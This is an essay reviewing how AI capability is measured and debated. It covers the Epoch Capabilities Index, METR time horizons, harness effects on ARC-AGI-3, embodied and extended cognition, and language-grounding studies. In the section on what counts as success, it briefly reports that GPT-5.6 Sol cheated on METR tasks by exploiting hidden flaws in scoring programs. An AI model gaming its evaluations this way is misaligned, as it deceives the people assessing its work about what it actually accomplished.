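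The scale has no natural zero, and only the differences between models' scores are meant to be meaningful. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later changed the scale so that the same model scored 150.

### When people take the same tests

A single scale fits test scores less well when it includes people as well as AI models. On the index, a more capable test-taker has a higher expected score on every benchmark. But most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in early versions of ARC and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have had the opposite results. One number per test-taker cannot reproduce both patterns.

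One extension of the index therefore gives each model and each group of people four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. When researchers fitted this version in the summer of 2026, the four abilities seemed to correspond to abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge. They had probably passed average people in abstract reasoning, but not experts. This version predicted held-out scores much better than the single scale did.

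This result is good evidence against ranking people and models on a single scale, but weaker evidence for these four abilities. Only 6% of the possible scores existed. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some human groups differently. The fourth axis consists mostly of tests that nobody has given to recent models.

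Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for ten AI models and found another kind of difference. In one test, players look for tokens hidden in boxes and should avoid opening boxes they know are empty. People found it hard to remember which boxes they had opened. The models had a full record of earlier moves, but often failed to use it when the boxes appeared only as an image. When GPT-5 also got a text description of the same position, its score rose from 0.631 to 0.989. People and models can therefore get similar totals for different reasons. The human sample was only 11 people.

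### Scales with unequal steps

A score may rank models correctly without showing how far apart they are. If you score 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and your friend scores 4, you are probably better at mathematics, but that doesn't mean you are 50% better. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that every existing measure of AI has this problem. To say that progress is speeding up, we need a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree on a thermometer represents the same change in temperature.

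The equal steps on the ECI come from the choice of an S-shaped curve. With a slope of 1, rises from 50% to 73% and from 88% to 95% on a benchmark each count as one unit. If capability rose linearly with the score, the first rise would be more than three times as large as the second. It is hard to tell from the data which curve is right. In one comparison, a logistic curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores, and a straight line cut off at both ends accounted for 86.8%.

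Lewis admits that changing the curve wouldn't change the overall results much. He is more worried about the tests. Epoch AI found that progress on the index sped up in 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Around the same time, many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and reasoning appeared. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. The acceleration may therefore have come partly from testing reasoning models on what they do best. Lewis concedes that his evidence is far from conclusive, since the same pattern would appear if models did improve faster and the newer tests happened to separate them more sharply.

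### What a time horizon measures

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks, uses a unit that seems easier to interpret. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and records which ones a model can complete. It then fits a curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes a person, and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half of the time. Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and $\alpha$ is 1 when we count in doublings. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter, so the model succeeds on it 88% of the time, compared with 27% for an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only about an hour and a half. All of these times are how long a task takes a person, not how long the model works. A horizon of 8 hours also doesn't mean that a model can do everything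 a person does in a working day.

Lewis shows that the exponential growth in time horizons and the roughly linear rise in the ECI are nearly equivalent. On METR's tasks, each additional 6% of tasks completed corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so steady gains in the share of tasks completed become exponential growth in hours. He adds that the time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty. A mathematics student can answer an exam question in minutes that would take a school pupil weeks of study, but we wouldn't usually call the student thousands of times better at mathematics.

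Treating hours as units of capability also produces an odd result. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. The 426-minute gain from this one update would be a bigger advance than all progress from the first computer to Opus 4.5. Lewis grants that this comparison is partly unfair, because the estimates become very uncertain at the top of the range.

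The curve fitting can also lower a model's score when the model does better. If someone edits the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed, its horizon falls by about 25%, because the best-fitting curve becomes steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. Lewis thinks this happens because METR combines two sets of tasks, one short and one long, that separate models to different degrees.

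A five-hour time horizon still means that a model completes half of the software tasks that take people five hours, which is a clear claim that METR can check. Using the number as a measure of general capability is more questionable, and METR has repeatedly warned against it. Extrapolating the trend to tasks that take months also assumes that those tasks differ from the tested ones only in length.

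Lewis prefers specific questions, each answered in its own units, and considers economic indicators the least bad general summary. He also leaves open the possibility that AI will one day get a proper scale, as temperature did. Early thermometers containing different liquids gave different readings, and physicists gradually improved both the instruments and the theory.

### An average can hide a zero

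In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from the hierarchy psychologists use to describe human intelligence and combined a system's results on them into one percentage.

Suppose that system A scores 0.6 on nine of the abilities and 0 on the tenth, while system B scores 0.5 on all ten. If the abilities count equally, their averages are

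$$A = \frac{9 \times 0.6 + 0}{10} = 0.54, \qquad B = \frac{10 \times 0.5}{10} = 0.50$$

A seems closer to AGI, but if its zero is for long-term memory, it would remember nothing it had learned the day before, and few employers would prefer it to B. An alternative, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. This reverses the order, giving A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.5.

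The geometric mean has its own drawback, because it is very sensitive to scores near zero. If A's memory score improves from 0 to 0.1, its ordinary average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55, but its geometric mean rises from 0 to about 0.50, about the same as B's. The ranking would then depend on whether a tester had given A a few marks or none for memory.

The right average depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. A service that only answers written questions does not need hearing, so an average that lets high scores offset a low hearing score does no harm. If every step of a job needs memory, though, poor memory may limit the result however high the other scores are. Users can judge this from the ten separate scores but not from the percentage alone.

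A system with full marks on all ten abilities scores 100% with either method, so the definition of AGI doesn't depend on this choice. The choice matters for claims that a system is, say, halfway to AGI.

### What counts as the system

Language models usually need additional software, called a harness, to act. The harness passes information to the model, carries out its choices and manages its record of what has happened so far. A test of a model therefore measures the model and its harness together.

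The choice of harness can have a large effect on a score. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing a model's working record. This 37-point difference is larger than the gap between Astra's standard score and the 30.16% that Claude Opus 5 had reached in July.

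The foundation uses the standard score to compare models, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure the model's own contribution. A customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's software might care more about the other score. On the reductive conception, one could say that the model had the ability all along and the standard harness limited it, while on the holistic conception the ability belongs to the combination of model and harness. Testing other companies' models with equally well-fitted harnesses would help to decide between these views. If all of them improved by similar amounts, the standard harness would look like a common obstacle. Very different gains would suggest that particular models and harnesses suit each other.

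Krakauer takes the holistic side. He compares testing a model without its tools to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down, and he concludes that intelligence belongs to the individual together with its tools. His comparison also supports testing people with their tools. Haznitrama and colleagues report that people playing the token game scored 0.900 from memory and 0.981 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had that record, so how they compare with people depends on which human score is used.

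It is useful to know that a cyclist is faster than a runner, but also who would win on foot. Similarly, testing models with the same harness lets us compare them, and changing the harness shows how much they depend on it. A single score is misleading when people quote it without saying which harness produced it.

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating by the model. Counting runs in which the model cheated as successes raises the estimate. Those runs are clearly failures if we want to know whether the model does the work we asked for. But finding a hidden flaw in a scoring program also takes skill, and someone worried about dangerous abilities wouldn't want to ignore it.

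### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject what they call the linear model, in which AI progresses along one line from narrow systems to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general if it covers more goals and more environments. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that anyone can add up the results across goals and environments without making arbitrary choices. One model could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible model could give it a very different score.

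They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", meaning only that AI has a pattern of strengths and weaknesses we aren't used to. One of their examples is image classifiers, which may mislabel a picture because of tiny changes that people can't see. Critics have taken such errors as proof that these programs understand nothing, but experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggested that the programs respond consistently to real features of the images that are invisible to us. People also make systematic mistakes with optical illusions, and we don't conclude that they lack intelligence.

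Neither a bizarre mistake nor a brilliant result is enough to tell whether an AI system has broad abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention IQ tests, on which language models can beat the average person. In people, a high IQ score goes along with many other abilities, but we can't assume the same is true of a model.

A system that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle may still be excellent at chess, but the mistake is a good reason to check its other image labels before a hospital uses it to read scans.

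One can accept most of this and still defend a single score, because a summary can predict well without being a cause. Suppose ten benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.73, the median Epoch AI found. The average of any five would then correlate with the average of the other five at about 0.93. If the correlations were only 0.43, as they were among the four most recent models in Krakauer's data, the two averages would still correlate at 0.79. As with tests of people, this would be true whatever caused the correlations.

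Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a linear scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak. Language models' scores on standard benchmarks correlate strongly, so a linear scale loses much less information about them, and most reasonable weightings of the benchmarks will give similar rankings. The objection is stronger when we compare models with people or use tasks unlike the standard ones. Haznitrama and colleagues found that models' combined scores on three tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks. But scores on one of the tests, a set of visual puzzles, hardly correlated with those averages (0.09), although they correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract puzzles. The 0.87 figure comes from only six models.

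A single number is also less useful for predicting whether a model will succeed at a particular task. The ADeLe Team rate each question by how much it demands of 18 abilities, such as attention and knowledge of the natural sciences, and profile each model on the same abilities. They tested the predictions on kinds of task that were new to the method. When a question the model answered correctly was paired with one it got wrong, the predictions gave the first a higher chance of success between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the model. These are the team's own results for 15 models, none newer than early 2025. Someone must also choose the 18 abilities in advance, so the method will miss any strange ability left off the list.

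## Theories and experiments on bodies, surroundings and interaction

An AI model's test score depends partly on the software around it, and holistic theorists believe that human intelligence similarly depends on bodies, tools and other people. In 2010 the enactivists Hanne De Jaegher, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Shaun Gallagher distinguished three meanings of "depends on". Something may help a process, be necessary for it to occur, or be part of it. In tango, a smooth floor helps, lessons are necessary for learning the steps, and a partner is part of the dance.

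Many holists claim that bodies or other people are part of cognition itself. Their best-known experiments often show only that these things help.

### Robots without a central model

In the 1970s and 1980s, a typical AI robot built a model of the room, planned a route through the model and only then moved. Rodney Brooks of MIT argued in a 1991 paper that a robot did not need the model if it kept checking the world itself. He built robots in layers that each connected sensing to action. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places.

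His group's robot Herbert collected empty drink cans from offices. One set of circuits drove Herbert until it faced a can but sent no signal to the arm. The arm's circuits monitored the wheels and made the arm reach when the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so if someone put a can in the hand, Herbert took it away just as it would a can it had found itself.

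Herbert's position in the room replaced an internal message, so for this task the surroundings were part of the mechanism. That proves only that such a design can work, and the task suited it because everything relevant was within range of the sensors. David Kirsh objected in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991) that people constantly deal with things that are absent. Planning next month's holiday, for example, requires thinking about events that haven't happened yet.

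Brooks later complained that critics had misread him. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review that shares its title with his 1991 paper, quotes him as rejecting traditional AI representations and explicit goals inside the machine, while allowing "partial models of the world". The disagreement is therefore about how much of a model a robot needs.

A published reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, accepts that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but denies that this requires robots. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments in them are cheaper. Many of today's AI agents work in such environments, where they run a command, read the error message and try again. These agents are embedded in an environment but not embodied, yet a holist who cares mainly about interaction should find them more interesting than a chatbot.

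### Enaction and the kitten carousel

Brooks wanted to build better robots, whereas the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed a new account of what cognition is in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). One of their main examples is colour. People have three types of colour receptor and pigeons have at least four, so two surfaces that look identical to us may look different to a pigeon, and neither animal is wrong. They concluded that a species' history of living with a particular body determines which colours it sees, and that colours are neither ready-made features that a brain detects nor inventions of the brain. They thought the same was true of the perceived world in general.

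A camera with four kinds of sensor would also distinguish surfaces that look the same to us, and nobody thinks that it enacts a world. Enactivists answer that nothing matters to a camera, whereas things matter to an organism because it has to keep itself alive (its organizational closure). This may be right, but it is an argument about life, and the facts about colour receptors don't support it.

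Varela and colleagues also cited an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. Held and Hein kept ten pairs of kittens in darkness except for three hours a day inside a striped drum. A pivoting bar joined each pair, so that when one kitten walked, the bar carried the other through the same turns in a small basket. Both saw much the same moving stripes, but only one produced the movement. Held and Hein then placed each kitten on a board between a shallow drop and an apparently deep one, with glass over both. The kittens that had walked stepped down on the shallow side in all 12 trials, while the carried kittens chose almost at random. After two days of running free in a lit room, the carried kittens behaved normally.

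Held and Hein concluded that animals must move themselves to develop this kind of vision. A 1970 follow-up supports their conclusion. Each kitten walked around with one eye open and rode in the basket with the other open. Later it avoided the deep side when using the first eye but not when using the second, so being carried hadn't simply made the animals timid.

Boredom is harder to rule out as an explanation. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues gave toy cars to some kittens to watch while they were carried, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to avoid the drop, although none of the kittens had walked through the scene. Research on human adults followed a similar pattern. Held's volunteers wore prisms that shifted everything they saw, and adapted to the shift after walking around but not after being pushed in a wheelchair. Several other laboratories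 then found that people could adapt without moving themselves. By the late 1970s most researchers thought that self-produced movement made adaptation easier but wasn't essential.

The experiments are good evidence that moving oneself helps, and they make it plausible that some kind of engagement is necessary for normal development. Enactivists can fairly reply that a kitten following a toy car with its eyes is active too. But if paying attention counts as activity, it is very hard to imagine a passive kitten that learns, so predicting that there are none is a weak test of the theory. The experiments also can't show that walking is part of seeing, because they measured what the kittens had learned after they had stopped walking.

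### Otto's notebook and the ship's chart

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that he therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They say that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in someone's head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

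On this view, Otto's notebook is part of his mind because he always has it with him, finds things in it easily and trusts it without checking, so not every book is part of its reader's mind. A language model resembles Otto if it loads a file of its own notes at the start of every session and treats them as true. A model that searches the web and compares several pages is more like a visitor to a library.

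Clark and Chalmers also cite research on the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Players often turn a shape on the screen to see whether it fits. Turning it 90 degrees this way takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the same turn takes about a second.

The Tetris result shows that using the surroundings helps. To argue that the surroundings can be part of a mind, Clark and Chalmers rely on comparing Otto with Inga. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think this is a mistake, because close contact with a thing doesn't make it part of what you are doing, any more than a running track is part of the runner. Both sides expect Otto to get lost without his notebook and disagree about where to draw the boundary of a mind, so an experiment is unlikely to settle the question.

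The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins had better evidence, because he recorded people at work. For *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he studied the navigation crew of a US Navy ship. Near land, the crew worked out the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors on either side of the ship sighted landmarks and reported their directions by telephone, someone wrote them in a log, and a plotter drew them as lines on a chart that crossed at the ship's position. Nobody did the whole calculation, and drawing the lines replaced a good deal of trigonometry.

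On one trip into harbour the main compass failed, and the crew had to calculate each direction by hand:

$$\text{true bearing} = \text{compass heading} + \text{deviation} + \text{variation} + \text{relative bearing}$$

Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism, and variation for the difference between magnetic north and true north. Three landmarks require nine additions if someone starts from scratch each time, but only five if they add the three shared terms once and reuse the total. The men struggled with the sums at first, but after dozens of bearings they settled into a steady way of sharing the work that none of them had planned.

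In Hutchins's study, talking, writing and drawing were plainly part of how the crew navigated the ship. Interviewing each sailor about what he knew wouldn't have revealed the routine that saved them. But this conclusion depends on treating the crew as the thinker. A lone sailor with a chart can do all the jobs in turn, so the study doesn't show that navigation requires several people. Pothos and Widdows make a related claim about science and technology, which they attribute to communities of knowledge that writing made possible and no individual could replace.

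### Meaning that neither person makes alone

In 2007, De Jaegher and Di Paolo introduced the concept of participatory sense-making. They argue that an interaction can take on a pattern of its own, which then affects what each person does and understands, and that people can create shared meaning in this way. They use the example of two people who meet in a narrow corridor, step aside to the same side, then both correct themselves and block each other again. Their efforts to avoid each other keep the pattern going, although neither wants it.

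Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart (2009) tested a very simple form of interaction with ten pairs of blindfolded people who couldn't hear their partners. Each person used a mouse to move a cursor along an invisible line and felt a tap on a finger whenever the cursor touched something. It could touch the partner's cursor, a decoy that followed the partner's cursor at a fixed distance, or an object that never moved, and all three produced the same tap. People had to click whenever they thought they had met their partner.

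| | Partner | Moving decoy | Fixed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all contacts | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Share of all clicks | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| Clicks relative to contacts | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Two-thirds of the clicks were correct because people touched their partner more often than the decoy. This doesn't show that they could recognise each other, since the bottom row shows that they were at least as ready to click after touching the decoy as after touching the partner. When two cursors met, both people felt a tap and turned back to find its source, so they kept meeting. When someone touched the decoy, the partner felt nothing and moved on, taking the decoy away.

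This is the best evidence in the section that interaction can be part of a cognitive achievement. The pair distinguished person from decoy, although neither member could do so from the taps alone. John Michael and Søren Overgaard (2012) argue that the result doesn't show that interaction is part of social understanding. The interaction explains why the partners met so often, but each person still had to judge whether a given contact felt like a partner, and the interaction didn't improve that judgement for contacts with the decoy. Tom Froese, Hiroyuki Iizuka and Takashi Ikegami (2014) later found that people were most clearly aware of their partner when the two had been adjusting their movements to each other. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show which caused the other.

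A 2008 simulation by Di Paolo and two colleagues poses a further difficulty for enactivists. The very simple agents they evolved found each other in the same task. If the agents were engaged in participatory sense-making, then it doesn't require living things. If they weren't, because they had nothing at stake, then the experiment with people doesn't demonstrate sense-making either without further evidence of what the encounter meant to the participants.

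Interaction may also be how children learn to think. *LLMs and the ZPD* (Wallis, 2026) applies the ideas of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that children learn adult ways of thinking in exchanges with adults. These exchanges happen in the "zone of proximal development", or ZPD. In one example, a toddler called Amara wakes up and says something like "duck". She may not be referring to anything, but her grandfather assumes she is, decides she wants to see the ducks and takes her to the pond. She first learns that the sound leads to ducks, and only later that it is a word for them.

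The story shows how a word could acquire a meaning between two people before one of them understands it. Wallis thinks that language models haven't learned words this way and only complete familiar practices, such as sounding convincing, but he doesn't test any models. Developers do train chatbots on people's reactions to their answers, which at least loosely resembles the grandfather's lesson, though a model usually learns from many reactions at once rather than during a conversation.

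### The intelligence of groups

Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave groups the kind of test battery that psychologists give to individuals. Across two studies, 699 people worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as brainstorming, visual puzzles and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and in the first study a single factor accounted for 43% of the variance in scores. Woolley and colleagues called this factor collective intelligence.

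Surprisingly, a group's score correlated only weakly with its members' own intelligence scores, at 0.15 with their average and 0.19 with the highest. It correlated at 0.26 with how well members could read emotions in photographs of people's eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower (a correlation of −0.41).

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) found nearly the opposite. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and taking turns made no detectable difference. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and doubted that there was a general factor, because it explained little of the performance on many of the tasks.

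A much larger analysis by Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021) covers 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It supports a general factor and finds that how the members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. Woolley co-wrote the analysis. The measures of working together came partly from the groups' behaviour during the tests, which may give them an advantage over tests that members took alone. Still, with so many groups, the factor is hard to dismiss as an accident of the first two studies. It is much less certain how much the members' own ability contributes.

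These findings are evidence that good interaction helps. A group's answer is by definition a joint product, so calling interaction "part of" the group's intelligence adds little to the finding. Although the studies attribute intelligence to groups, they still measure it on one scale. A general factor in groups, as in individuals, could arise from many overlapping causes.

### Knowing by taking part

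The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke offers a way of describing what a test of facts might miss. He distinguishes four kinds of knowing, which we can apply to someone who has moved to a foreign city:

- Propositional knowing is knowing that something is true, such as when the last train leaves.
- Procedural knowing is knowing how to do something, such as getting through a crowded station.
- Perspectival knowing is knowing what a situation is like from where you stand, including what stands out as important.
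- Participatory knowing comes from being shaped by a place and a role in it, so that you and your surroundings fit each other.

A newcomer may have the first three kinds of knowing and still suffer culture shock. They know the facts and the routes and can see what is going on, but they have no place in it. In Vervaeke's terms, an agent and its "arena" shape each other over time. The regular customer has habits that suit the café, the staff know what to bring, and participatory knowing consists in this fit. Vervaeke thinks participatory knowing is the deepest of the four kinds and that the others grow out of it. He connects it with relevance realization, the ability to pick out what matters from an unlimited number of things.

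Participatory sense-making requires at least two interacting agents, but one agent alone could have participatory knowledge, such as a hermit's knowledge of a forest.

The scheme is useful for sorting claims, and most people will recognise culture shock, but experiments haven't yet tested it as a theory. A test would need to match people on facts, skills and perspective, then check whether those who fit their surroundings better still do better at some task. The kitten carousel experiment comes closest, since both kittens saw the same stripes but only one walked among them. But the difference between the kittens could equally be procedural, meaning a difference in skill.

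### What language models know about flowers

Language models have an enormous amount of propositional knowledge and, until recently, had learned almost all of it from text. Trott explains in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that if human understanding of language crucially depends on having a body, then a model trained only on text can't understand language, or at least not as people do.

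Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested whether language models' lack of a body shows in how they rate words. They took two large surveys in which people had rated words on many features, and put the same questions about some 4,442 words to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Some questions were about features such as how pleasant or how large a flower is, and others were about how much people experience a flower by smelling it or through actions with the hand or the torso. When the researchers asked the models how much they themselves experienced such things, the models replied that they had no bodies. The researchers then asked how much human beings experience them, so the study measures the models' knowledge about human experience.

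For each feature, Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with one another. The models passed in 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensory features, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on bodily action. GPT-4 made all six of the passes on the senses and bodily action.

This standard is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose that half of the variation in each person's ratings reflects a shared opinion and the other half is personal. Two people's ratings would then correlate at 0.5, but the shared opinion alone would correlate with each person's ratings at about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. A model that has learned the average opinion from text can therefore agree with people better than they agree with each other. This makes the model's success on pleasantness less impressive and its failure on bodily action more striking.

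Models trained on images as well as text did better, especially on features related to sight. Xu and colleagues ranked 18 features by how closely people's ratings of each one followed their ratings of visual experience. This ranking accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Images may have helped, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways that OpenAI hasn't published. In the same study, DeepSeek-V3, trained on text alone, performed about as well as GPT-4, which is a reason to doubt that images explain the improvement.

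These are old models by now. Xu and colleagues collected the OpenAI ratings in mid-2023, so the exact scores say little about current systems.

### Knowing something and thinking of it

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, for four associations with each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the models' answers into sensory or motor experience, feelings and inner states, social matters, and purely verbal association, then compared the mix for each word with the mix that people had produced.

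The best model's profile correlated with the human one at 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. They resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models weren't reliably better. The people in this first comparison answered in German about the German words, which might have widened the gap, but a second comparison with different words and categories gave nearly the same result (0.33 against 0.91).

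When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to rate 751 nouns directly on 14 features such as emotion, touch and movement, the best model scored 0.76, compared with 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. The researchers also found internal features in Google's Gemma models that tracked sensory and social content. Strengthening these internal features made the models produce more answers of the matching kind.

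The models evidently know a lot about how words relate to experience but don't draw on it as people do. An enactivist would expect this, because awe comes to mind unprompted for someone who has stood in front of a painting, while a model has to be asked about it. Another possible explanation is that developers train chatbots to give informative answers, so a chatbot asked for the properties of "justice" may treat the request as a vocabulary exercise. Comparing the models with versions from before that training would help to separate the two explanations. The human figures are also for whole groups, and any one person would match the group less well.

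The three models that Chlapanis and colleagues examine most closely can all interpret images, yet the gap remains. These results count against the idea that images simply make up for the lack of a body.

### How much of the body is in the text

Defenders of language models reasonably reply that people with bodies wrote the training text, and wrote constantly about what hurts, what smells and what is too heavy to lift. On this view, language can act as a substitute for a body. Xu and colleagues mention people blind from birth whose understanding of colour words resembles that of sighted people. The comparison with language models is imperfect, since blind people can touch, hear and move around, and touch provides some of the same information as sight.

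An experiment with a small network supports the reply more strongly than ratings do. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could then read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the network's next moves changed to suit the altered board. Wallis argues that language models which play chess only complete the performance of a good game, without considering the pieces. The Othello result shows that training a network to complete move lists can lead it to represent the board, even though the board is never part of its input.

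Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tried to bring out bodily knowledge in GPT-4o-mini with extra training. Before training, the model's ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight were slightly negatively correlated with human ratings (−0.08), although it can process images. The researchers trained it on people's ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on another 1,572. The correlation between how similar pairs of words were for the model and how similar they were for people rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

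The new ratings included none for the test words, so the model's large improvement on those words must have relied on information it already had about them. Much of the relevant information was probably present before the model was trained on the ratings. Training on Dutch ratings also raised the English score, to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model's match with people's ratings of bodily action improved from 0.11 to 0.35.

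The success also depended on the training format. When Wu and colleagues trained the model with questions and answers, it hardly improved at giving ratings. The information that brought out its knowledge came from people who had consulted their own experience. The result supports the claim that text contains much of what people have learned through their bodies, but a model may need help from someone with a body to organise it.

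Learning from text is also inefficient. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. A child can learn how roses smell by smelling one, without needing thousands of sentences about it.

More importantly, all of these tests call for answers in words or numbers. A person can correctly rate how much "cycling" involves the legs without being able to ride a bicycle. Google DeepMind trained its RT-2 model (2023) on text and images from the web as well as on records of a robot arm at work. In situations missing from the robot records, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier model trained mainly on robot data. The web material helped it recognise unfamiliar objects and follow new instructions but, according to its developers, didn't teach it any new movements. In Vervaeke's terms, it gained propositional knowledge from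 the web but not procedural knowledge. Later robots may have narrowed this gap, and a physical skill learned in simulation would count against the view that learning such skills requires a real body.

Human and animal experiments can't settle what a machine needs. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) argues that connecting symbols to the world is a separate requirement, which making models larger won't meet by itself. Yet he admits that human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study. We can't tell from one example which of its features are essential and which are accidents of how it arose. He responds by keeping only the features that any general intelligence would need, but identifying them takes knowledge that a single example can't provide.

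Machines make it possible to repeat Held and Hein's experiment with better controls. Mototaka Suzuki, Dario Floreano and Di Paolo did this with small wheeled robots in 2005. The robots developed their vision either while steering themselves or while being moved, and the two conditions led to different visual systems and behaviour. A modern version could give two identical large models the same video and let only one of them control the camera. If the passive model then learned just as quickly to handle objects, it would be hard to argue that a machine has to act to learn what the active model learned.

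## Arguments that no algorithm can cope with an open world

Some theorists think they can show by argument alone that no program will ever have general intelligence, whatever body or training it gets. They say that an algorithm, a procedure that a computer can carry out step by step, works in a small world where everything is specified in advance, while living things cope with an open world where not everything is. Another group grants that the mind is an algorithm but claims that nobody could feasibly find it by learning from examples.

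### New uses for an engine block

An engine block powers a car, but it can also hold down papers, and you can crack a coconut on one of its corners. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, use examples like this to argue that AGI is impossible. In outline:

1. General intelligence requires finding and using new affordances, the possibilities for action that things offer to an agent. Someone with a leaking ceiling, for example, might plug the hole with a cork wrapped in a waxy rag and hold it there with duct tape.
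2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and you can't deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can only make deductions from a fixed stock of categories, its "ontology".
4. An algorithm therefore can't find a use that wasn't already in its ontology, at least implicitly.
5. So AGI is impossible within the "current algorithmic frame" of AI research.

The second premise is plausible. If you know that an engine block works as a paperweight, you can infer that it is heavy, but not that it has hard corners. The problem is the fourth step, because a program may be able to find things that nobody can list. For example, nobody can list every sentence of English, but a program with an alphabet of 26 letters can write a new one.

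Roli and colleagues would call this mere combination. They compare a program's world to Lego bricks, which fit together in a huge number of ways, but only those their shapes allow. A person with sticky tape and a cutter can ignore the shapes. But a robot's basic categories can be much finer than bricks. Suppose a robot arm has seven joints, each of which can turn either way or stay still at each step. The programmer has specified only 21 joint movements, but over 20 steps they allow $3^{140}$ sequences, or about $6 \times 10^{66}$. Some of those sequences might bring a coconut down on a sharp corner, even if the programmer never thought about coconuts.

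The fourth step depends on what "implicitly" means. If everything that a robot's joints and camera could lead to is implicit in its ontology, the step is true but doesn't distinguish robots from people, who also have a fixed set of muscles and nerve endings. If the word means something narrower, we need a reason to think that learning can't go beyond what is implicit in the ontology.

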